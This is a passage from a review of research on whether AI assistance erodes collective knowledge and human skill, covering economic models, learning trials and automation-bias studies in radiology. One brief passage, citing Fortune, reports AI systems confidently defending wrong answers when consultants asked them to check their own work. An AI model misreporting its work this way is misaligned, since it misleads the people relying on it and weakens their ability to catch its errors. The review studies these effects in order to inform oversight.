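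A society that comes close to this state will fall all the way into it if α is below 5/4. Near zero, the effort needed to keep the stock steady shrinks with the square of X, so when X falls tenfold, the effort needed falls a hundredfold. But people also put less effort into learning, because they gain less from it. Their effort falls only tenfold if α is 1.5, which leaves more than enough to rebuild the stock, but about 316-fold if α is 1.2, so the stock keeps shrinking.

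If α is below 5/4, doubling one's effort makes the next unit of effort less than 19% harder. If the return to effort then halves permanently, people cut their effort to less than a sixteenth of what it was. Such a drastic cut doesn't fit somebody who merely studies a bit less. It is easier to imagine where people drop an activity altogether, as many drivers have done with planning their route.

In this range, a society with moderately accurate AI can settle at either zero or a high level of knowledge, depending on whether it starts below or above a tipping point. As AI becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the high level falls until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting point, so a small improvement in AI can cause a large drop in knowledge in the long run.

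If α is above 5/4, there is no trap in which the loss feeds on itself, and any positive stock eventually returns to a single stable level. That level still falls as AI becomes more accurate, and approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit.

### The best level of accuracy, and how to enforce it

Acemoglu and colleagues judge AI by long-run welfare, meaning the value of people's decisions minus the burden of their effort. More accurate AI improves decisions directly but reduces the general knowledge behind them. The direct gain soon shrinks. Increasing Y from 1 to 4 raises people's chance of getting their own case right by 27 percentage points, but increasing it from 4 to 9 adds only about four. Each further loss of general knowledge, however, does more harm because less of it remains. Under a mild technical condition, welfare in the model therefore rises with accuracy up to some finite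 level and falls beyond it. That level may be zero, so even modestly accurate AI may not help.

In the model, better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare. If more people share their findings, the same effort produces more general knowledge, which makes effort more worthwhile. Better pooling also lowers the tipping point and lets a society withstand more accurate AI. But when pooling is already extensive, the accuracy a society can withstand grows only with the logarithm of its capacity for pooling, so it would have to square that capacity to withstand AI that is twice as accurate. Better forums and libraries would help, but they could easily fall behind if AI improved quickly.

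The paper's other remedy is for a regulator to limit the accuracy of the AI system's recommendations by adding random noise to them. Acemoglu and colleagues call this garbling. The regulator would first impose a moratorium, suppressing the recommendations entirely so that people had to learn for themselves. Once general knowledge had passed the tipping point, the regulator would allow AI again, with its accuracy permanently capped at the best level.

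*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the MIT Stone Center, which issued the paper, says the analysis shows that such a two-phase policy is necessary in general. This is too strong, because the paper says the moratorium is unnecessary if the initial stock of knowledge is high enough. A moratorium would also fail if the stock had fallen so low that even a society without AI could not rebuild it. The paper ranks policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so five-year and fifty-year moratoriums rank equally. A government therefore can't use the model to judge whether the ban would be worth the harm to the people living through it.

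Kallel and El Louadi think a cap would be politically infeasible in most cases. No company wants to make its product worse, and one that did it alone would lose customers to its rivals. International rules would be hard to write, because accuracy has many dimensions, and hard to verify. The states that lead in AI would have little interest in agreeing to them. A regulator would also have to explain to today's patients why they should get worse advice for the sake of future ones. Kallel and El Louadi see more hope in warnings like those on medicines, or in rules for single sectors, since some professions already restrict how their members give advice.

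They prefer to strengthen professional bodies, open repositories and universities, which a country can do without waiting for others. Thiemo Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, also wants public institutions that reward people for checking knowledge as well as producing it. But he expects resistance to this too, because the United States and, to a lesser extent, the United Kingdom specialise in businesses that profit from private information, such as finance, marketing and data brokerage.

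### Training the next generation

Much professional knowledge is never written down. Junior staff learn it by working beside skilled colleagues. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models this tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to put into words. Nobody can verify how much of it an expert has passed on, so employers and novices cannot write a contract that pays for it properly.

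In Ide's model, the economy grows because only the most knowledgeable experts manage production, and each of them trains several novices, so the best practices spread. Better automation of entry-level work increases output as soon as firms adopt it, but it may reduce growth and welfare if it moves novices away from the best experts. This can happen even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, so a government that counted only those jobs might miss the damage. Technology that lets more novices learn from the best experts raises growth in the model.

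*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in a model where workers gain skill from the tasks they do and some later become managers. If workers can learn a great deal on the job, the economy can settle into either of two lasting states, one with more learning than the other. Cheaper automation raises welfare in the state with more learning, but in the other it tips the economy into a trap in which people have too few skills. The same fall in the price of AI might therefore help one country and harm another, depending on how much their workers were already learning. The ideal policy in this model includes a tax on automation profits but does not limit AI's accuracy.

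*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) explains, without a formal model, why firms might not notice the problem in time. Managers can easily see what they spend on wages, and AI's output looks plausible, so they conclude that AI has replaced the skill needed to produce it. They hire fewer beginners, and the harm appears only later, when something breaks and few people understand the system. Rohde draws on existing studies of software work and extends the argument to other trades by analogy, which gives a reason to look for the pattern in those trades but is not evidence that it exists there.

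The decline could also begin before AI can do the work, if people and employers stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to make those skills obsolete. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student choosing a ten-year medical specialisation, for example, has to guess what the specialty will be worth in ten years. If enough students guess that AI will take over, the specialty will run short of people even if they guessed wrong. A hospital short of specialists then has more reason to buy AI, which makes the next class of students more pessimistic.

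### A simulation of people who stop practising

The models so far concern what people choose to learn. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, instead simulate how an existing ability fades when people delegate the work. They describe the change in ability H, which runs from 0 to 1, as:

dH/dt = a(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, a is the rate of learning and b is the rate of forgetting. People learn only from the work they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some ability. Because of the small number ε, people with no ability can still learn, but very slowly. People delegate more when the AI's capability K exceeds their own ability and when others around them delegate.

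In simulations with 100 people over 200 steps, average ability stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80. It falls to 0.594 when K is 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, where ability falls most steeply, and the threshold stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary their assumptions. The name comes from an ecological model in which a richer food supply destabilises the balance between predators and prey, as better AI does here to the balance between people and their tools.

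They also simulated rules that reserve part of the work for people without AI. The table gives the model's output for K = 0.90.

| Share of work done without AI | Average ability at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 20% rule, or one day in five without AI, leaves people's ability at 0.305, which is 92% higher than with no rule. That is less than a third of the maximum, although Park and colleagues say that the rule preserves most of people's ability. It is also well below 0.5, which they treat as the minimum for resilience. Only the 40% rule gets people above that level. Breakdowns also raise ability in the simulation, because each one forces people to practise. Ability settles at 0.127 if AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time.

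These numbers depend heavily on what Park and colleagues assumed. They estimated the rate of forgetting in four fields from published studies of lost skill, but used only one observation per field, which is too few to test the shape of the equation. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using the spread of the internet to represent delegation. The fit was close, but they acknowledge that it cannot show technology caused the scores to fall. They say current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

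They placed real systems on the scale by dividing AI scores on exams and coding tests by the scores of human experts. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold is real, and if test scores indicate how useful AI is at work, AI passed it years ago and heavy users should be losing ability steeply. Park and colleagues warn that such scores may overstate real competence, so AI may not have reached the threshold yet.

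### Would people really stop learning?

The results of all these models depend on people practising or learning much less once AI helps them. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to AI help, although the collapse model's result depends on it. They expect the response to vary between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, and many of them enjoy being good at their work. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less responsive. The collapse model might therefore fit home cooking or personal finance better than surgery.

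Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that receive AI at different times and recording how much each contributes to shared knowledge. This would be useful, but it wouldn't locate the threshold of 5/4, which depends on how effort changes with the return to effort. The comparison would measure how effort changes with the accuracy of AI, and they acknowledge that it would not recover the model's underlying parameter. People may also move their discussions to places researchers cannot see. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell after ChatGPT appeared, but some of the same reasoning may continue in private chats and company wikis.

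People might also spend the time they save on learning something else. A radiologist who no longer reads routine scans could study rare diseases and publish the results, and general knowledge might grow. Kallel and El Louadi say that the collapse mechanism would fail completely if people systematically redirected their effort this way.

Park and colleagues tested a version of this with two skills. When AI was good at only one of them and people put all the time they saved into the other, their average ability rose slightly, but when AI was good at both, people lost both. This result rests on the same assumptions as their others, but it shows that the objection holds only if there is some valuable work that AI does badly and that people are still willing to learn.

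Past warnings about new technology are another reason for doubt. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and critics later had similar fears about printing, the telephone and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi think this record should make people more skeptical of the latest warning. But they also point out that earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted what people had worked out, whereas AI can work things out itself.

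### Who else could keep knowledge alive

In the basic collapse model, new general knowledge comes only from people. Kallel and El Louadi call this the assumption most vulnerable to evidence and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. AI may also help people share what they learn, for instance by helping a doctor write up a difficult case for publication.

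Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this objection in the same paper. In one extension, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in every period. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. In another, AI pools human knowledge better as it becomes more accurate, but knowledge still disappears in the limit unless pooling improves fast enough. A companion model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), examines this pooling.

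The remaining disagreement is about whether AI makes more discoveries of its own as its advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi assume it does, and in their version the stock of knowledge can grow. They may be right about fields where a machine can check its own results, such as formal proofs and games. They are less likely to be right about cases such as a new disease or a change in tenants' problems with landlords, where somebody has to find out what is happening before any system can learn from it.

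Kallel and El Louadi also say that AI's recommendations become less reliable as general knowledge is lost, and they treat this as a distinctive prediction of the theory. In the original model, AI's accuracy is fixed and only the usefulness of its advice falls, so this prediction does not follow from it. If AI's advice stayed accurate for decades, that would be evidence against Kallel and El Louadi's version but not against the original.

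Older people could also keep knowledge alive. In the collapse model, everyone lives for a single period and faces the same incentives. Robbins considers this a serious omission in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, which draws on research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and others. They argue that human longevity evolved partly because women past childbearing age helped to provide for the young. Experienced people likewise pass on and check knowledge because they care about their successors or their reputation, and AI doesn't remove those reasons. If even a few people keep contributing after everyone else stops, zero shared knowledge is no longer a steady state.

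Robbins is right about the mathematics, since a constant contribution from older experts works like the constant contribution from AI in the extension. But it only guarantees a minimum level of general knowledge, which may be low. The supply of such experts is also not constant. Today's senior doctors and engineers learned by doing the junior work that firms are now automating. If their successors never do that work, general knowledge could stay above the minimum for thirty years and then fall below it. Robbins proposes paid posts for senior practitioners to check and correct what AI produces, which would use existing experts but not train new ones.

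People may also adjust when AI gives them bad answers. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reviews several models of this kind. In one, as in the collapse model, relying on AI can leave people worse off than before it existed. In another, people avoid this outcome by learning for themselves whenever an answer copied from AI fails. They have to notice the failure, which is easy if a program crashes but harder if an investment performs slightly worse than it might have.

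### What scarce skills might earn

Someone with more faith in markets would say that a shortage of skill corrects itself. If most people stop learning to do something, the few who still can will be able to charge more, and the higher pay will persuade others to learn. The collapse model rules this out because people in it only make decisions for themselves and cannot sell what they know. In real economies, consultants, publishers, research laboratories and universities all pay people to produce or pass on general knowledge.

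Some evidence suggests that experience has kept its value. *Learning by Doing*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, reports an analysis in which employment of early-career workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had grown 13% less since 2022 than that of their peers in less exposed fields, while employment of experienced workers had held steady or grown. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. These figures measure employment, not pay. Employers may be rewarding a skill that AI cannot replace, or they may be relying on experienced workers without developing people to succeed them.

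A premium for experience does little for beginners if nobody will hire them. Novices also have to pay for training now, in money or low wages, in the hope of high pay years later, and in anticipatory disinvestment they lose that hope. Firms that train novices also bear a cost, but competitors can hire those workers once they are skilled. Professions have dealt with these problems before through apprenticeships, licensing and public funding, which people created because wages alone didn't produce enough training.

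High pay also rewards only what a person can sell. A programmer may earn a great deal for fixing a system and nothing for explaining the solution to strangers, so the market may preserve a skill in a few well-paid people while publicly shared knowledge shrinks. If AI does the work as well for less money, the skill will earn no premium. A society might still want some people to keep the skill in case the system failed, but it would have to pay for that, as it pays for a fire brigade even when there are no fires.

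### From knowledge to political control

These models mostly address the first step of the argument, whether people stay capable. They explain why individuals and firms might let skills and shared knowledge decline even if everybody would be better off keeping them. But they measure only knowledge, ability, growth and welfare. Nobody in the collapse model votes, governs or sets a goal for society, so the model can show that losing knowledge leads to worse decisions, but not that people lose the power to make them.

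People can also lose influence even as their incomes rise, which is called relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues add that rapid growth could hide this loss. The outcome might look like a success in a model that includes only people's welfare.

To show that general knowledge gives people political control, one would need evidence that people with more of it judge AI better, and that governments and companies then act on their judgement. In a commentary, Fetzer argues that financial markets reward firms for predicting and exploiting people's behaviour, and give them reason to prefer customers who plan poorly and have little self-control. He fears that free societies could lose the ability to govern themselves democratically as a result. The incentive is believable, but he doesn't test whether citizens who know less have lost influence, or whether they would regain it by learning more.

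## What experiments show when AI help is taken away

The economic models assume that people learn less once AI does part of their work. The most direct way to test this is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. The groups should be about equally able at the start, so a difference in their scores probably comes from the AI.

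Such a gap can arise because people who practised with AI learned less than people who practised without it, even if nobody lost a skill. Most of the trials tested people who were learning or practising something, not experts at their usual work, so they are evidence about never-skilling more than about deskilling.

### How much worse people do without AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the procedure. In each of four 90-minute sessions at a school in Turkey, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised on a set of problems, then took a closed-book exam on similar ones. Some classes practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor,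 which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers. The remaining classes used their books and notes. Practice and exam both counted towards the students' grades, so they had a reason to try.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students who had only their books, but on the exam they scored 17% lower. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher during practice and about the same on the exam.

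*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter trials with American adults recruited online. In one, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

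Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. The exclusions removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more of its weak solvers. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the trial with 667 people, testing them on easy fractions before anyone had help. The gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%), which is the better estimate, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been chance. In a separate trial with reading questions, people who had used AI answered 76% correctly, against 89% in the comparison group, and skipped 8%, against 1%.

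In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years' experience. Shen and Tamkin did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Everybody could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterwards without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower than the other group, out of a possible 27. The assisted group had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

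The table shows the number of people analysed in each trial and the gap in unaided scores on a 100-point scale. The last column shows this gap divided by the typical spread of scores, which makes tests of different difficulty easier to compare.

| Trial | People | Practice with AI | Gap in score | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 12 problems | 17 points | 0.45 |
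| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 11 problems | 6 points | 0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 5 problems | 13 points | 0.42 |
| School mathematics, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 across all three groups | Four sessions | 5 points | 0.19 |
| School mathematics, GPT Tutor | Same trial | Four sessions | Under 1 point | 0.01 |
| Programming library | 52 | Up to 35 minutes | 15 points | 0.74 |

Accounts of all three studies give the loss as 17, but they measure it differently. In the fraction trial, the loss was 17 points out of 100. In the school trial, it was 17% of a low average score, or about five points. Shen and Tamkin also report 17%, though the loss was 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%.

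The loss was about 0.2 standard deviations in both the school trial and the repeated fraction trial, which have the most participants. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person who had practised with AI would rank about 42nd from the bottom among 100 people who had practised without it. The loss among programmers is much larger, but small trials often exaggerate effects. In a pilot with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations.

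Online trials also depend on participants following the rules. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% and about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help on the final problems, but some may have ignored the request. Cheating could have hidden part of the loss or exaggerated it, depending on which group cheated more.

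### Why the gap appears

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch". The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" GPT Base's mistakes don't seem to explain the harm, though it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. If its mistakes had misled students, they should have done worst on exam questions that resembled the problems it got wrong. But its errors had little effect on exam scores, even though they lowered practice scores a great deal. A newer model that is nearly always right would give students even less reason to work through a problem themselves.

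Among the programmers, the comparison group ran into a median of three errors while coding, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them without an assistant. Many of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. On the later quiz, the two groups differed most on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). This suggests that people learned by getting stuck, though Shen and Tamkin's analysis by question type was exploratory and not registered in advance.

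Liu and colleagues think motivation suffers too. People who get answers in seconds may start to feel that ordinary work takes too long, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can do. A simpler explanation for the skipped fraction problems is that people were annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up. Annoyance can't easily explain the school result, because those students were taking an exam for a grade. The evidence that AI reduces practice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

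People don't always notice that they have learned less. Students with GPT Base did not realise they had done worse on the exam, and students with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. A student with this impression has no reason to practise more. The programmers who used AI judged themselves more accurately. They reported learning less, and some said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the library.

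These experiments support the assumption that people put less effort into learning when AI helps. They do not show how steeply that effort falls as AI improves, and the collapse model depends on that.

### How people use the assistant

In the repeated fraction trial, Liu and colleagues asked people with access to AI how they had used it. The 61% who mainly took answers from it later solved 65% of the problems on their own. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. Because people chose how to use the AI, these results don't by themselves show that taking answers did harm or that asking for hints was harmless.

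However, another 12% said they had not used the AI at all, and they solved 89%. They had practised under much the same conditions as the comparison group, so avoiding AI can't explain why they did 12 points better. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, though this had not shown up in the easy test beforehand. The same could be true of people who asked for hints.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and found six ways of working with the assistant. Average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39% among people who had it write all the code, gradually came to do so, or repeatedly asked it to find their mistakes. People who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and those who asked for explanations along with the code averaged 68%. The highest average, 86%, came from people who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood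 the result. But that group had only two people, and no group had more than seven. Typing out the assistant's code by hand took longer than pasting it but made no notable difference to quiz scores.

Steven Randazzo and colleagues found a similar pattern among consultants, reported in the working paper *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* and summarised by Harvard D^3, a research institute. "Cyborgs" worked with AI continuously, "centaurs" gave it selected parts of the job, and "self-automators" handed over most of it. According to On EdTech (2026), an education technology newsletter, about 60% were cyborgs and 14% centaurs, leaving roughly a quarter as self-automators. Cyborgs became better at using AI and centaurs deepened their knowledge of their own field, while self-automators gained neither skill.

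Cyborgs worked closely with AI but sometimes asked it to check its own work and then accepted its confident defence of a wrong answer, Fortune (2026) reports. Centaurs avoided this more often because they kept control of the analysis. All the consultants had the same tools and task but chose how to work, so the differences in what they learned may come partly from differences between the consultants themselves. For example, a consultant who wanted to learn would probably have delegated less.

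Even heavy use of AI may go with greater skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI help, such as fewer failed attempts at each problem. Among recent entrants who qualified for the ICPC, an international university contest, those whose records had shifted furthest in this direction tended to do better without AI. But programmers also fail less often as they improve. And those who let AI replace their practice may never have qualified, which would leave them out of the comparison. Yao argues that contests without AI are useful because two people can produce the same work with AI and have very different skills.

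### Tools designed to teach

Researchers can avoid the problem of choice by randomly assigning how people use AI. The school trial came close to this by randomly assigning classes a chatbot that gave answers or one that gave hints. The hint-giving version, GPT Tutor, removed almost all of the loss. However, it also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so the hints may not account for all of the difference. Although GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, its users learned no more than students with a textbook.

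Other studies have found that AI can teach as well as ordinary methods, or better. Vanzo et al. (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, ran a randomised trial in four high school classes learning English. Students who did interactive homework with GPT-4 learned as much as those with traditional homework, and one group learned significantly more. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received help written by ChatGPT gained 17% on mathematics questions, against about 2% for those with no help. This shows that AI explanations can teach, though doing better than no help is a weak test.

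A larger benefit may come from letting AI choose what a student practises. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* describes a randomised trial in which an AI tutor chose problems for each high school student and raised final test scores. The article is a short second-hand account, so the result needs confirmation. If confirmed, the gain is nearly as large as the loss from GPT Base.

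Tools can also encourage people to think before they ask. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentoring programme helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning. The programme focused on strategy and did not give answers. MIT Sloan suggests requiring employees to answer questions before they start a conversation with AI.

A teaching tool works only if people use it, and many would rather have the answer. In the Turkish school, a teacher and another member of staff watched each class to make sure students did not open other websites. A student doing homework alone could ignore the hints and ask an ordinary chatbot. Liu and colleagues expect such measures to help only a little while answers are so easy to get. They want AI companies to build systems that take the user's long-term ability into account, as a good mentor does. But a company that did this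 might lose impatient customers to its rivals.

### How long the effect lasts

Students in the school trial took each exam straight after practising, and the adults in the fraction and reading trials took the test within minutes. The programmers' whole session lasted about an hour. We can't know from these results whether people would have caught up by the following week.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) ran a longer study, in which 67 people tried to tell real news items from fakes in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy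 on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and almost all of the drop came from failing to spot fakes.

Participants did better when they came to a session fresh. Their accuracy before talking to the chatbot was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the loss therefore seems to have worn off between sessions, so the study gives little support to the claim that AI did lasting damage. Nor can it show that AI caused the short-term drop. Everybody used the chatbot, so Rani and colleagues had no comparison group and could not rule out that people got tired or lost interest. Participants also had little reason to be wary, since the researchers had removed in advance the six items that the chatbot misjudged.

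In the study, when the chatbot asked more guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better on fakes afterwards. This is a useful hint about design, but Rani and colleagues looked at 21 conversational strategies, and some would appear to help by chance alone.

Popular accounts of lasting harm often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, a search engine, or no help. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions and remembered less of their own essays, and some effects lingered when they later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

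This is weak evidence of lost ability. A person who lets a machine do the writing will naturally use their brain differently at the time. Only the last session tested what happened when ChatGPT users wrote alone, and the people who had been writing without help switched to ChatGPT then, so they could not serve as a direct comparison. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) also criticises the statistics and the brain measurements, and warns that the effects may be inflated. It also notes that the original paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about which group quoted its own essays more accurately in the last session.

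There is some stronger evidence that the effect can last. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025), who found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. *PAUSE* also describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. The analysis covers a far longer period than any of the trials, but nobody assigned the students to use AI, so other changes in their schooling may have contributed.

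*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference between short and long periods of AI use. This offers mild reassurance that harm does not build up over time. But the length of use does not measure how long any effect lasts afterwards, since a student can use AI for a whole term and take the test the next day.

### Experts, and skills that still matter

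These trials don't show whether an expert would lose a skill built up over years. The programmers were experienced, but Trio was new to them. The comparison group scored higher at every level of experience, so experience did not seem to protect programmers from learning less with AI, though it might still protect what they already knew. The evidence about established experts comes from observing them at work, as in the study of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI.

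To test experts properly, researchers would have to randomly assign professionals to work with or without AI for months, and test all of them unaided before and after. Employers might not agree to withhold a tool they had already paid for. Comparing people's ordinary work with their unaided results is easier but misleading. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments that allowed AI than on supervised exams. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so it was impossible to tell how much of the gap was due to AI.

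Which skill people fail to learn also matters. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions and reading are foundations, because a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra or with judging an argument. For an adult with a calculator, being unable to multiply fractions may not matter. Shen and Tamkin chose their questions with supervision of AI in mind. They left out writing code, which an AI system can do, and tested whether people could find faults, read code and understand the ideas behind it. Their trial therefore comes closest to testing the second step of the argument, that capable people can correct AI, although the quiz didn't test whether people could catch a real error in a working system.

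It is even harder to extend these averages to a whole society. A loss of 0.2 standard deviations might matter little for most people but still greatly reduce the number who can do the most demanding jobs. Suppose a job needs someone in the top 2.3% of current ability. If everyone's ability fell by that amount, only about 1.4% would still qualify, so nearly 40% fewer people could do the job. The trials don't show whether the best performers lose as much as everyone else. If Yao's contestants are typical, the most skilled people may be the ones who use AI to practise better, and a society could keep its experts while the average person learned less.

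## Whether skilled people catch AI errors

Keeping some experts helps a society control AI only if those experts notice when the AI is wrong. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, long before today's chatbots.

Experimenters measure whether skilled people catch AI errors by comparing their accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is deliberately wrong. Better experiments also test the same people without advice, because a low score might otherwise only mean that the cases were hard. The planted error can be a false alarm, which can lead people to see something that isn't there, or a missing warning, which can lead them to overlook something that is.

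### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

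| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Accuracy on cases where the AI gave bad advice fell below 20% among the inexperienced readers, 11 radiologists who had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the Daily Mail, wrongly attributes that figure to experienced specialists. This error would make skill look useless against bad advice, but the very experienced readers got more than twice as many of these cases right as the beginners did.

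Experience protected readers only partly, though. Over the 40 test cases, the table's percentages work out to about 62% correct for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced. Somebody who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The three groups' results were very similar when the suggestions were right, so a hospital whose AI system was nearly always right would have trouble telling from its everyday results which doctors could manage without it.

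The size of the effect may not carry over to real clinics. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than deployed systems make, and that no patient's health was at stake. Frequent errors could bias the result either way, because they give readers more chances to be misled but also more chances to become suspicious. The weakness also isn't limited to AI advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

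### Later tests with real systems

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial program that looks for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in blood vessels, in the brain. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the program and once without. The program had marked something harmless as an aneurysm on half of the scans.

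Without the program, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at these places. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program. This is the clearest evidence that expertise can protect people from an AI system's false alarms. However, each group had only three readers, so one unusual radiologist could change the result.

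The program also helped the people it misled. The inexperienced readers found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with AI, while the very experienced readers found 94% alone and so had little room to improve. Radiologists who doubt a finding may also not act on that doubt. Two told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a finding they doubted because ignoring it could have legal consequences.

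Kim and colleagues did not test aneurysms that the program overlooked, and a missing warning may mislead readers more easily than a false one. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases less when they had AI. Their results without AI show that they had the skill to find most of these cancers, but they used it less when the AI marked nothing.

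In a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, also reviewed by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Experiments on automation bias measure what people do when the machine errs, not how often it errs, so the findings above don't show that AI makes screening worse overall.

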